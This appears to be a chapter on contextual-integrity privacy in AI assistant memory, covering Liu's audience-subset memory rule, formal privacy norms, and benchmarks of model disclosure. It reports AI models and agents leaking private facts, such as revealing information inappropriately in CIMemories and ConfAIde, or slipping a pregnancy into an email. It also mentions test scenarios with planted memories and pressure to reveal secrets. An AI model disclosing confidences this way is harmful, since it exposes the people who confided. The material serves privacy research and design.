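The intersection rule also has a more serious gap than lost summaries. Sam made his three requests, about Tuesdays, the hospital and the desk, in front of the whole team, so the rule would let the agent tell the whole team that he is probably having chemotherapy. This lets the norms for the lower-order facts govern the inference, an assumption that Nissenbaum rejects. The intersection can exclude recipients, but the system also needs to check whether the derived item's content is appropriate for those who remain. Storing the requests separately isn't enough either, since MemJoin shows that a model can join separate records when they appear in the same prompt.

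### What a refusal gives away

An assistant that tells Maya it can't discuss Sam's medical matters has confirmed that he has some. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents assert from memory, calls this an existence side-channel, because the refusal reveals that a record exists. The proposed remedy is to make certain internal outcomes look identical to the person asking:

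reply when the agent has no record = reply when it is withholding one.

This is why Liu's system answers "not found" in both cases. *Stored Is Not Supported* presents the condition as a policy about what the asker can observe and claims no cryptographic guarantee. Liu likewise excludes side channels from the system's guarantees, and a difference in response time between the two cases could be such a channel.

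Identical replies to a single question may still not be enough. Maya could ask why each of her colleagues was away last week. If the assistant answers "client visit" for one and "training course" for another, "not found" for Sam stands out. To hide his reason, the assistant would have to handle all such questions the same way, for example by sharing everyone's hours but not why anyone was away. It could then truthfully tell Maya that it doesn't give reasons for absence, which is better than claiming to have found nothing when it has a record.

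Hiding that a record exists can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. If Priya uses a channel where she isn't entitled to the reason for Sam's absence, and the assistant answers her question about it with "not found", she may record the absence as unexplained. A better reply to her, whether or not the assistant has a reason stored, is that reasons for absence come from the absence form or from the employee. She then knows where to ask, and the reply reveals nothing about Sam.

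## The terms on which a fact was told

Sam wrote to the office assistant privately, and his purpose was to keep his calendar right. The privacy and the purpose both affect who may hear the reason, and both are part of the transmission principle, the terms on which information passes. Sam sets some of these terms when he tells the assistant something, and the assistant must follow them afterwards. Others, such as whether Priya needs the reason, come up only when she asks.

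### What the agent would have to remember

Confidentiality requires the recipient not to pass the information on, and reciprocity requires information to flow both ways. Nissenbaum points out that a video camera in a public place removes reciprocity, because passers-by can't see whoever is watching the screen.

Needing a fact is easy to confuse with being entitled to it. A colleague who covers Sam's clients needs to know when Sam will be back, whether or not the rules entitle them to, while an auditor may be entitled to see every absence record without needing any particular one. Consent makes a flow depend on somebody's agreement, which is irrelevant when the flow is compelled, as when a witness has to answer under oath.

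Real terms often combine several principles. In the slides *At the Intersection of Ethics and Technology* (2016), Nissenbaum gives the example of American taxpayers, who must report their income to a tax authority that must keep it confidential except as the law requires. She quotes Andrew Mellon, the Treasury Secretary, who explained in 1925 that people report honestly because the information goes no further than the government, and compared reporting income to confiding in a lawyer. A condition can also have its own conditions, as when a search requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause. An agent that stored only "compelled" or "authorised" would lose part of such a term.

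| Principle | What the agent would record with the fact | What it would have to know later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Who confided it, and who else shares the confidence | Whether the person asking is one of them |
| Reciprocity | What each side tells the other | Whether the exchange is still mutual |
| Need | Why the person told it | What the asker is doing, and whether the task requires the fact |
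| Entitlement | The rule that gives someone a right to it | Whether the asker holds that position and is acting in it |
| Consent | Who agreed, to which flow, and for how long | Whether the agreement covers this request and still stands |
| Compulsion | Who demanded it, and under what authority | Whether the authority is genuine and reaches this fact |
| Sale | The buyer and the permitted uses | Whether this use is among them, and whether the context allows a sale at all |

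Sometimes a person shares a fact on the condition that nobody writes it down. *Rounds in the General Hospital* (2026) discusses a patient, Mr A, who feared both deportation and a gang's retaliation for his cooperation with the police. He asked his doctor to leave his immigration status out of the medical record, which health workers and patients now share. If Sam asks an assistant not to record his diagnosis, it has to use the diagnosis only for its current reply and save nothing about it. Even the note "Sam doesn't want his diagnosis recorded" would reveal that he has one.

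### A norm written in temporal logic

In 2006, Barth and colleagues showed how to test such terms against a history of messages. After each message, the record of who knows what grows, because the recipient now knows whatever the message contained. An informational norm is a statement that the whole history has to satisfy. They wrote these statements in linear temporal logic. The Economist's *The logic of privacy* (2007) prints one of their norms, from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an American law on financial privacy. With shorter names for the parties, it is:

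send(bank, outsider, personal information) → previously send(bank, customer, notice) ∨ eventually send(bank, customer, notice)

The arrow means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". In words, if a bank sends a customer's personal information to an outsider, then it has already sent the customer a notice or will send one later. The bank is the sender, the outsider the recipient and the customer the subject. Everything after the arrow is the transmission principle.

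"Eventually" sets no deadline. A bank that keeps putting off the notice never breaks the norm at any particular moment, because it might still send the notice tomorrow. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) presents a later logic that includes clock times, so it can express the same act's rule that customers must get a privacy notice at least once every 365 days.

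Conditions about the future also make it less clear what it means to comply now. Barth and colleagues defined an action as weakly compliant if it meets every requirement that applies at present, and strongly compliant if some possible continuation of the history would satisfy the whole policy. Suppose the assistant may tell Priya why Sam is absent provided it notifies him the same day, but another rule forbids messaging staff on leave, and Sam is on leave all day. Telling Priya complies weakly, since the notification isn't due yet, but not strongly, since nothing the assistant does afterwards can satisfy both rules.

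Most policies contain several norms, some of which permit flows while others restrict them. A flow has to satisfy at least one permitting norm *P* and every restricting norm *R* that applies to it:

(*P*₁ ∨ … ∨ *P*ₙ) ∧ (*R*₁ ∧ … ∧ *R*ₘ).

According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the 2006 work expressed norms in first-order logic, which can refer to every person and every message, but could enforce only the propositional part, which handles a fixed list of yes-or-no statements.

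A program that enforces a norm also takes the norm as given. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a design for searching an organisation's documents, describes the norm as an input to the framework. If an office adopted a rule that managers may hear every diagnosis, the program would correctly approve each disclosure under that rule. Barth and colleagues drew their norms from legislation. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) instead collected users' expectations and turned them into rules in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, but a program that enforces those rules still can't check whether they are good.

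### Which terms a program can check

A program can apply a term on its own only if its records show whether the term is met. Terms that depend on who was present are the simplest to apply, since chat software usually tracks who was in a conversation when somebody spoke.

When terms depend on a time or an event, an agent needs a clock or a log to follow them. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) gives the norm that a doctor may send a patient's record to a specialist when the patient requests a referral, and a clinic's software can log that request. An office assistant often has no record of the event. If Sam tells the assistant it may mention his transfer "once I've told my manager", he will probably tell her in person, so the assistant will have to ask him whether he has. If he says "delete this on Friday", the assistant can check the date, but it must also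 find every memory derived from the fact, and researchers have measured agents failing to forget facts that users deleted.

An explicit permission is easy to check if the agent saved exactly what it covers, as Liu's system does with its grants.

Recognising need, care for someone or the purpose of a context requires judgement. Datta, Blocki and colleagues observe in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that American privacy law often depends on purposes and beliefs, which no database holds. For example, a hospital may alert the police to a patient's death if it suspects a crime. Software can look up who is a police officer, but not whether the hospital suspects a crime.

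DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much of the law a computer could still help to enforce. Of the 84 clauses they formalised from HIPAA, the American health privacy rules, 47 would need little or no auditing of individual transmissions, as would 12 of 15 clauses from the financial act. Access control alone couldn't reduce auditing this much, because nearly all the HIPAA clauses involve a purpose or a belief. It would also take some analysis of an organisation's procedures in advance. The office's absence form is one such procedure, because with it nobody has to judge Priya's purpose each time she opens the form.

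Where the records run out, Datta and colleagues let a statement be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm settles as much of a rule as it can and returns the rest. Suppose the assistant may tell someone the reason for Sam's absence under this rule:

(the asker works in human resources ∧ the asker is recording an absence) ∨ Sam has agreed.

When Priya asks, the program confirms her job and finds that Sam hasn't agreed. The remaining condition is that Priya is recording an absence, which the assistant can settle by sending her to the form. Datta and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated logs covering the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule and proposed that people could also run it before they act.

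The method assumes that each message is already labeled with the kinds of information it contains. DeYoung and colleagues relied on people to classify free text. Language models can now do much of this classification, although Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe what a document contains but not decide who should receive it. In their design, the transmission principle appears on a document's label only as an explanation. Access depends on the asker's role and relationship to the subject, so a term such as "until Friday" would have no effect unless somebody changed the permitted roles on Friday.

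### Terms that nobody stated

People seldom state their terms, because they are usually clear from the context. Patients, for example, don't ask their doctors for confidentiality at each visit. Unstated terms can also have unstated exceptions. Nissenbaum's 2016 slides include the norm that one may not share a friend's confidences "except, perhaps, with one's spouse", and friends could easily disagree about whether that exception applies. If Maya and her husband use the same household agent, it might pass on to him something a friend confided to her, which some friends would expect and others would resent.

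Where the context doesn't settle the terms, the agent needs a default. DeYoung and colleagues found that HIPAA forbids disclosure by default, while the financial act permits it. Applied to Sam's message, the first default would stop the assistant from telling Maya his hours, and the second would let it tell her about his health. A better default is to share what Sam's purpose in writing requires, in this case his hours, and treat the rest as confidential.

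A designer might have a language model read each message and attach a term such as "confidential" or "team only". That one guess would then govern every later flow, even though another run might have produced a different term. Thornton and colleagues had models label the same documents five times with an identical request. The differences between runs altered between 13 and 124 decisions about who could read what, depending on the model and its settings. It is safer to save who told the fact, in which conversation and for what purpose. The assistant can then reconsider the terms when somebody asks for the fact, and Sam can correct them.

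### Permission for one occasion, and permission withdrawn

Sam tells the assistant, "You can tell Maya why I'm out on Tuesday." Two weeks later he has another appointment, and Maya asks again. His permission covered one appointment and one person, so the assistant should ask him before explaining the second absence, or before explaining the first in a channel with twenty members. It can apply these limits mechanically if it stored the permission as a complete flow with an expiry date, but not if it stored "Sam is happy for Maya to know about his health".

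A permission can also be too narrow. DeYoung and colleagues found HIPAA unclear about whether a stated purpose limits only the transmission or everything the recipient does afterwards. Under the stricter reading, if a doctor sent a blood test to a laboratory for analysis but forgot to allow billing, the laboratory couldn't charge for the analysis and so wouldn't do it. If Sam lets Priya have his reason only for the absence record, payroll may be unable to work out his sick pay. When the assistant asks Sam's permission, it should mention the uses that normally follow.

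An agent that passes on a fact also has to pass on its terms. Under the financial act, an outsider that receives information from a bank may pass it to another outsider only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. But DeYoung and colleagues noticed that this rule binds only those who received the information from a bank, so the second outsider, who got it from the first, may pass it to anyone. They proposed extending the rule to any information that originated at a bank. Separately owned agents could create the same gap. If Sam lets Maya's agent tell Tom's agent something in confidence, Maya's agent has to tell Tom's that it is confidential.

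A check that Sam once agreed will still pass after he has changed his mind. Datta and colleagues give a simplified hospital policy with this weakness, since it requires only that the patient consented at some earlier time. DeYoung and colleagues' version of the financial act's opt-out rule avoids it by using the operator "since". Adapted to Sam, the condition is:

(Sam has not withdrawn permission) since (Sam gave permission).

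This holds if he gave permission and has not since withdrawn it. The opt-out rule also requires the bank to have given notice long enough ago for the customer to object, and this requirement suits an office. If an assistant announced at nine o'clock that it would share reasons for absence with team leaders and began five minutes later, nobody would have a chance to object.

If Sam withdraws his permission, the assistant can stop sharing the fact, but Maya will still know what she was told. The American rule on children's online privacy lets parents have their children's information deleted and also lets them forbid further collection (Federal Register, 1999). Sam may want the assistant to stop telling people about his treatment but still keep his Tuesdays free, in which case deleting everything would be a mistake. "Forget what I said about Tuesdays" could mean that he wants everything deleted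 or only that he wants the assistant to stop sharing the reason, so the assistant should ask. If he wants the reason deleted, the assistant should also remove it from any calendar invitations it has sent.

Programmers can check some of this before the software runs. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) describes a method by Vanezi and colleagues for testing whether a system's design complies with European rules on withdrawing consent and erasing data. This can show that a deletion command reaches the right records, but not that a language model will treat "actually, keep that to yourself" as a withdrawal of consent.

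### "My manager said you could tell me"

Maya asks why Sam is away and adds that her manager said she could know. Her message is only evidence that the manager gave permission. In Thornton and colleagues' design, the wording of a request doesn't affect access, so nobody can get a document by claiming to have approval. The drawback is that even if Maya is telling the truth, she gets nothing until someone updates the records.

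The assistant could check with the manager instead, as long as its question doesn't reveal Sam's medical appointment. It could ask, "Maya says you authorised her to see reasons for absence. Is that right?" Asking "Did you tell Maya she could know about Sam's medical appointment?" would tell the manager about the appointment. The children's privacy rule gives a reasonable standard for this check. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, defines verifiable consent as any reasonable effort, given the available technology, to ensure that a parent has received notice and given authorisation. In an office, a reply from the manager's own account would probably be enough.

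Even if the manager confirms it, she can delegate only the authority she has. In most offices, her authority to decide who covers Sam's clients doesn't give her a right to know his medical reasons, so she can't give Maya that right. If a rule does entitle the manager to a reason so that she can arrange cover, Maya may have it only if Maya is arranging the cover.

### A confidence and a danger to someone else

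Suppose Tom writes to the assistant in private that he will be waiting for Priya after work on Friday, and that she will be sorry. He has every reason to expect confidentiality, but Priya may be in danger.

The best-known human precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman who was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

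The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they might warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. The majority also wanted any disclosure to be discreet and to preserve the patient's privacy as far as preventing the harm allowed. In dissent, Justice William Clark argued that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or be less open in it, and that violence would increase. Both sides relied on the purposes of mental health care. As with disease reporting, only evidence about how patients behave could show which side was right.

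American health law makes other exceptions for danger. DeYoung and colleagues note that patients lose the right to see their own records if access would endanger them or someone else.

The therapist's duty doesn't transfer easily to an assistant. A therapist has examined the patient and answers to a profession for the judgement. The assistant has only two lines of text, and Tom's plan could be something harmless, such as beating Priya at table tennis. The assistant also talks to far more people than a therapist, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose it has a million users, 10 of whom are planning violence, and it recognises 9 of them but wrongly suspects one in every thousand of the rest. It would then report about 1,009 people, of whom 9 were planning violence.

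If the exception were written as a formal norm, it would depend on a belief that Tom is dangerous. Datta and colleagues' algorithm would return that condition as unknown, so a person would have to settle it. The office should therefore decide in advance who receives such messages and tell the staff that confidences have this exception. Some of them will then confide less, as Clark predicted of patients, but keeping the exception secret would deceive them about the terms on which they spoke. Whoever receives Tom's message can ask him what he meant, or call the police if there is no time. If the threat looks real, Priya needs to know about Friday, but not what else Tom has told the assistant.

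## A rule based on who was present

Chat software keeps a list of who is in each conversation, and a program can use that list to decide which memory items go into a prompt, without needing a language model to interpret what anyone meant. Most products do this by giving each person, conversation or project a separate memory. Liu proposed an alternative in August 2026 and extended it in September. The agent keeps one memory and labels every item with the people who were present when it recorded the item.

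### What separate memories keep out

In November 2025 OpenAI began letting several people talk to ChatGPT in one group chat. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory in these chats or save new memories from them. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, one user complained of repeating the same information and asked OpenAI to load the memory of whoever had created the group. That would have given the whole group access to everything the creator had told ChatGPT in private. OpenAI began closing the feature on 9 July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

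ChatGPT still has shared projects, in which up to 100 people can use the same chats and files. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a shared project can't draw on any member's own memories, and chats outside the project can't refer to conversations inside it. Both restrictions remain if the owner later removes everyone else, even though only the owner can then read the project.

Other companies treat group conversations similarly. According to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), Meta AI remembers only what people tell it in one-to-one chats. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release, a personal agent can by default use one private conversation to answer in another, unless its owner has separated direct messages by sender. OpenClaw describes groups and channels as "neither recall sources nor recall destinations".

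These barriers protect private facts, but they also stop the assistant from using facts with a person who has already heard them. Suppose Sam tells Maya and Priya, in a group chat that includes the office assistant, that he will be away on Tuesday mornings in March. The next day, Maya privately asks the assistant when she can meet him in March. Maya was in the chat and Sam meant her to know, but an assistant with a separate memory for each conversation could suggest a Tuesday morning, because it can't use what Sam said there.

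Labelling each item with one user's name doesn't solve this because, as Liu points out, a user belongs to several audiences. The label "Maya" would cover both what she told the assistant in confidence and what she said in front of the team, so the software couldn't tell which it may repeat to the team.

A separate memory can also leak when the membership of a conversation changes. Claude Tag, Anthropic's workplace assistant, keeps notes for each channel. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, if a private channel became public, new sessions there would no longer read what Claude had saved while it was private. Under Anthropic's current rules, the notes stay with the channel and Claude keeps reading them. If five people in whom Sam had confided discussed Sam's treatment in a private channel and later opened it to the whole company, Claude could draw on those notes in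 front of everybody.

### Everyone here now was there then

Let *V*(*C*) be the set of people who can see the current turn of conversation *C*, and let Aud(*m*) be the audience of memory item *m*, the people who were present when the agent recorded it. In its basic form, Liu's rule puts the item into the prompt only if

*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*m*).

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so everyone who is present now must have been present then. Being present means belonging to the conversation, so a colleague who was in the channel but never read the message counts as present.

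Suppose a personal agent is helping its owner, *o*, arrange a dinner with Alice, *A*, and Bob, *B*. The owner tells the agent privately how much she can spend. Alice mentions in her own chat with the agent that she is pregnant and won't be drinking. In a group chat, all three agree to have dinner on Friday. The restaurant's address is public, so its audience is *U*, the set of all participants. Liu counts the owner as present in every conversation, because the agent takes part on her behalf. The table shows which items may enter the prompt in each conversation.

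| Item | Audience | Owner alone {*o*} | With Alice {*o*, *A*} | With Bob {*o*, *B*} | Group {*o*, *A*, *B*} | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | {*o*} | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Pregnancy | {*o*, *A*} | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Friday | {*o*, *A*, *B*} | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Address | *U* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule never passes an item to a person outside its audience. If Bob is in the conversation but wasn't present when Alice spoke, then Bob is in *V*(*C*) but not in Aud(*m*). *V*(*C*) is therefore not a subset of Aud(*m*), so the rule keeps the pregnancy out of the prompt. The same argument applies to any viewer and any item.

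The same test gives Bob back what a separate memory would have lost. Suppose everyone in conversation *C*₁ is also in a larger conversation *C*₂, and the rule allows item *m* in the larger one. Then

*V*(*C*₁) ⊆ *V*(*C*₂) ⊆ Aud(*m*),

so the rule allows *m* in the smaller one too. Bob can ask the agent about Friday in his own chat because he heard about it in the group. Information can pass from a larger gathering to a smaller one made up of the same people, but never in the other direction, which is why Liu calls the confinement one-way.

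The software sets an item's audience from the list of participants and ignores the text, so nobody can widen the audience by what they write. If Bob tells the agent in private, "Everyone should know that Alice is paying", the item's audience is still {*o*, *B*}. If Bob's claim is false, it can still mislead the owner, because the rule protects confidentiality but doesn't check whether a memory is true.

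### When the software doesn't know who is there

If the list of participants is missing, out of date or inconsistent, the agent treats everyone as a viewer, *V*(*C*) = *U*, and only public items pass the test. Liu includes in *U* an anonymous participant who stands for anyone the software can't identify. Only public audiences contain this participant, so no private item can pass by mistake.

If the uncertainty arises when the agent is about to save something, it refuses, because any audience it chose would be a guess. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a similar precaution, in which the software skips one kind of automatic save if it has no valid audience to attach. The drawback is that the agent becomes forgetful when it fails to identify someone. If Alice writes from a new phone number that the software doesn't recognise, the agent can give her the restaurant's address but can't confirm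 that the dinner is on Friday.

### Letting someone else know

People often decide later that somebody else may know a fact. The September version allows this through explicit grants, each of which adds one more permitted audience to one item. With grants, the rule for item *m* at time *t* becomes

*m* may enter if *V*(*C*) ⊆ *A* for some *A* in {Aud(*m*)} ∪ Grants(*m*, *t*),

provided that the item and everything it came from are still current, meaning that nobody has deleted, replaced or withdrawn them. The software compares *V*(*C*) with each permitted audience separately and never merges them.

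As with Sam's permission for Tom, separate grants to Bob and Carol wouldn't let the agent mention Alice's pregnancy in a chat with both. If Alice doesn't mind them discussing it, she can make one grant to the owner, herself, Bob and Carol together, which also covers any smaller group of them.

To revoke a grant, the software deletes its record, and the change takes effect the next time it calls the model. When someone such as Bob leaves, the software deletes him from every stored audience and grant. Liu describes these operations but didn't test them. They also don't specify who should decide whether to make a grant. A grant requires an authenticated decision about a particular item, but the formula is the same whether Alice made that decision or the owner made it for her.

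### The two evaluations

The August paper tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios. They included pressure to reveal the owner's private facts, conversations with contradictory participant lists, and planted memories. No forbidden item entered a prompt, and the agent fell back to public items in all 16 cases with uncertain viewers. The scenarios couldn't show how much the rule improves on ordinary retrieval, because Liu defined the comparison method as one that always includes the forbidden facts.

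The September evaluation used real searches. A program generated 10,000 histories of conversations among several people, on subjects such as family travel and housing inspections, and recorded who was present at each point and which items answered each question. Six methods searched these histories with the same keyword ranking and put at most five items into each prompt. Two applied Liu's rule before ranking, each in a differently built store. A third ranked everything first, took the top 20 and then discarded the forbidden items. A fourth computed Liu's rule in another way, by keeping a list for each person of the items that person may see and using only items that appeared on every viewer's list under the same permitted audience.

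Recall here means the share of relevant items a method found, counting only items the viewers were entitled to see. The figures come from questions where the history also contained eight similar facts about other people.

| Method | Prompts containing a forbidden item | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search everything | 82,266 of 100,000 | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each session | 0 of 60,000 | 74.0% |
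| Rank first, then discard forbidden items | 0 of 60,000 | 97.2% |
| A list of permitted items for each person | 0 of 60,000 | 97.2% |
| The rule, in a flat store | 0 of 100,000 | 97.2% |
| The rule, in a graph store | 0 of 100,000 | 97.2% |

Separate memories also leaked nothing, so the reason to prefer the rule is its better recall. Separate memories missed about a quarter of what the viewers could properly have seen, while the rule missed about 3%.

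More surprisingly, searching everything found less than searching only what the viewers may see, because a prompt has room for only five items. In the exposed prompts, forbidden items took nearly three of those places on average and pushed out the ones that answered the question. On questions about facts that had changed over time, recall from searching everything fell from 97.4% with no similar facts about other people to 61.6% with eight. Under the rule it stayed at 97.4%, because the search excluded those facts.

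The size of this advantage depends on how many such facts the generator planted. All six methods did equally well on 2,549 questions from three existing benchmarks, which don't record who may see each fact. Ranking the facts first and discarding the disallowed ones afterwards matched the rule only because eight similar facts were too few to fill the 20 places it considered. If a hundred people in an office had told the assistant about their Tuesdays, this method might discard all 20 facts and be left with none to answer from.

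Liu also predicted that with the rule, the agent would less often answer a question about one person with a fact about another. The experiment did not confirm this. AI judges found 7 such mistakes in 9,984 answers when the agent searched everything, and none in about 9,965 answers from each store that used the rule. The planned statistical test could not have confirmed the prediction, because it could detect only a difference larger than about 0.17 percentage points, and the observed difference was 0.07. If the methods were equally prone to the mistake, all seven would come from searching everything only once in 128 times. This favours the prediction, but Liu hadn't planned that comparison.

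When the agent searched everything, 82% of prompts contained a forbidden item. This figure measures what So and colleagues call exposure, so it is only an upper limit on how often the model could have repeated such a fact.

### Why the count had to be zero

In these tests, an item is forbidden when none of its permitted audiences includes everyone present. The rule excludes exactly those items, so if the program works, the number of forbidden items in the prompts must be zero. Liu acknowledges that this result holds by construction. The 200,000 clean prompts are therefore not evidence that 200,000 attacks failed.

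The tests show that the program implements the rule. Liu checked whether they would detect faults by running them on 71 deliberately broken versions of the program, made by changes such as reversing the subset relation or leaving out one of the viewers. The tests detected the fault in all 71 versions.

The proof's most demanding assumption about the rest of the system is that the messaging service reports the right accounts and the software matches each account to the right person. If the software wrongly assigns Bob's phone number to Alice, the rule will give Bob everything that Alice may see, even though the rule is working correctly. The same happens if Bob picks up Alice's unlocked phone. Liu considers identity the part that a company deploying the system must invest in. Liu found that treating doubtful identities as unknown prevented exposure but always reduced legitimate recall.

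The agent also has to apply the test on every route from memory into the prompt. The agent in the August paper had three kinds of store, for recent messages, long-term summaries and a graph of linked facts, and it applied the test at a different point for each. A developer can easily miss a route. Liu cites a shared-memory service whose developers reported that fetching an item by its identifier bypassed the limits on who could read it. OpenClaw's release notes list the fix "Keep private root memory out of shared chats", which suggests that its separation of private and group conversations had a similar gap.

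### Attendance or permission

*Collaborative Memory*, a 2025 system by Rezazadeh and colleagues, is the closest earlier design. It also keeps one shared store, records where each item came from, and filters what an agent can read before it reaches the model. The filter relies on graphs of which users may work with which agents, and which agents may use which resources, at a given time. According to Liu, *Collaborative Memory* takes its permissions as given, whereas the audience rule uses who was in the conversation to determine who may see an item. *Collaborative Memory* can also edit an item before passing it on, while Liu's system either includes the item whole or leaves it out.

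A rule based on attendance needs no maintenance. People in a chat create the right audience just by talking there, and the rule protects an informal remark as much as an official record. But attendance is a poor guide to what someone's job entitles them to know. Priya works in human resources, so she may be entitled to know why Sam was absent, even though she wasn't there when he gave the reason. A permission system can account for this if someone has set it up and keeps it accurate.

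A written policy can cover much more, as in Thornton and colleagues' gate for document searches. For sensitive documents, the gate requires both a permitted role and a recorded relationship to the person the document is about, so a doctor can't open the chart of a patient assigned to someone else. A role counts only in the context that grants it, so the gate also blocks a doctor who is acting as an administrator. In a test, the gate's decisions matched its policy for all 2,520 combinations of requester and document, which, like Liu's result, follows from the design.

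Somebody with authority has to write the policy, and it applies to whole documents, so a record that contains a diagnosis and a billing code gets one label. That may be acceptable for a clinic's files, but an assistant that saves hundreds of remarks a week would need either an administrator to label them all by hand or a model to do it, and Thornton and colleagues found models unreliable at labeling. For an office, it would make sense to use attendance as the default rule for conversation and add permissions only for recurring duties, such as recording absences.

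### Where the rule departs from contextual integrity

The rule in effect applies the same norm to every fact, that what people say stays among those present. This norm suits confidences but is too strict for much of what people say at work. Sam told the assistant his hours privately, so only Sam may receive them, plus the employer if the assistant counts the employer as its owner. When Maya asks for a meeting, the rule keeps both the reason and the hours out of the prompt, although Sam gave the hours so that colleagues could plan around them.

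A grant can fix this if the assistant stored Sam's hours as a separate item. Sam, or the office through an announced policy, could grant the whole staff access to the hours, and any smaller group of colleagues would then pass the test. But the rule identifies recipients by name rather than by role, as Nissenbaum does. The grant therefore covers only the people who worked there when Sam agreed, and a colleague who joins in April can't see that Sam is away on Tuesdays until someone updates it.

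### An owner who may see everything

Liu's design includes the agent's owner in every audience, which people who write to the agent may not expect. Suppose the owner is on a plane, and Alice and Bob use the group chat to ask her agent which Saturday she is free for a surprise party. A human assistant would help them and not tell her. The agent records their plan with the audience {*o*, *A*, *B*}, so the rule allows it to tell the owner when she asks what is happening that Saturday.

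A shared office assistant may have no such owner. The subset test still works if the designer removes *o* from all the sets, but two problems can arise. When an agent combines items from different conversations, their audiences may have nobody in common, so no one can use the result. Removing a departed colleague could also leave an item with no reader. Making the employer the owner would avoid both problems, but it would also give management access to everything Sam types.

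### Facts that everyone already knows

The rule can also block information that all the viewers already know. Suppose Alice tells the agent about her pregnancy in her own chat, and Bob, who has heard the news from her, mentions it in his. The agent now has two items, with audiences {*o*, *A*} and {*o*, *B*}. The rule blocks both items in the group chat, although all three people know about the pregnancy.

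Liu accepts this deliberately. To combine the audiences, the software would have to decide that the two items state the same fact, and a mistake would expose a private fact. Keeping the audiences separate also protects privacy. Alice may not know that Bob has told the owner's agent about the pregnancy, and Bob may have heard the news from someone Alice had asked to keep it secret. If the agent mentions the pregnancy to all three, each of them learns that the others know. Under contextual integrity, that would be a further flow of information, with its own subject and norms.

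### Messages written for someone else

A more practical gap is that the rule doesn't check what the agent writes. Suppose the owner asks her agent to email Bob about the wine. Only she is present, so *V*(*C*) = {*o*} and every item in memory may enter the prompt, including Alice's pregnancy. The agent might then write to Bob that one bottle will do because Alice isn't drinking at the moment. The test worked as designed, since it checks only who can see the conversation, and Bob couldn't. Liu leaves the authorisation of actions, such as sending an email, to future work.

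Personal agents do much of their work in this kind of private conversation, so the gap is large. A developer could narrow it by having the agent write the email in a fresh prompt with Bob added to the viewers, so that the pregnancy would fail the test. But the prompt would also have to include the owner's instruction. If she had written "Alice is pregnant, so order less wine", the software couldn't remove the reason without interpreting the sentence.

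### The same people in a different context

Under the rule, two conversations have the same audience whenever they have the same members, whatever their purpose. Suppose Sam, Maya and Tom play football together and make up a project team, with a chat for each, and Sam's agent takes part in both chats. On Saturday, Sam tells the football chat that he missed the match because he was hungover. On Monday, in the project chat, Maya asks the agent to draft a note on why the client's report is late. Because the chats have the same members, the rule allows Sam's remark into the agent's prompt, and the agent could write in the note that Sam had a heavy weekend.

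Maya and Tom learn nothing new from this, but a remark that Sam made to friends has become an explanation of his work. In Nissenbaum's framework, the recipients are the same people in different roles, and the terms of sharing have changed too. The rule can't detect either change because it checks only names.

A developer could add the channel to each item's label and let facts from the football chat appear only in that chat, but this would bring back the separate memories that the rule was meant to replace. If Sam had said in the football chat that he would be travelling on Monday, the project team would need to know, and the agent could not tell them. Something has to read the remarks about the trip and the hangover and judge which one belongs in a note about a late report. In current agents, the language model makes that judgement.

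## How well current models judge what may be passed on

A rule based on who was present leaves some judgements to the model. To measure how well models make them, researchers write fictional cases, label the facts that each task needs, and count what the agent passes on. An agent that never repeats anything has a violation rate of zero, so researchers also report completeness, the share of the needed facts that the agent passed on. Critics dispute whether such tests measure contextual integrity at all, but the tests show how often models depart from a fixed set of labels.

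*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time in ConfAIde, a 2023 test.

### One person's facts across many tasks

*CIMemories* tests a simpler case than the office because it covers only one user's facts and the outsiders that user writes to. It can show whether Sam's own agent would mention his health in a letter to his landlord, but not whether a shared assistant would tell Maya about it.

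The researchers invented ten people, with an average of 147 facts each, and gave each person about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. Every prompt contained all of the person's facts. To label so many combinations, the researchers asked GPT-5 which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share. GPT-5 answered as someone who guards privacy closely, as someone pragmatic about it and as someone unconcerned, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. A violation is therefore a disclosure that GPT-5 estimated even a person unconcerned about privacy would object to.

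Each model wrote five replies to each task, and another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which facts the replies revealed. A fact counted as violated if any reply to any task wrongly revealed it, whereas completeness is an average. These are the results for six of the eight models.

| Model | Facts violated at least once | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
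| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

Of the six models tested, GPT-4o revealed the least information that it should have withheld, and also the least that the tasks needed. Stronger models have since replaced all six, so the exact rates matter less than how they grew with use.

If a single reply reveals a fact with probability *p*, at least one of *n* replies reveals it with probability

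1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

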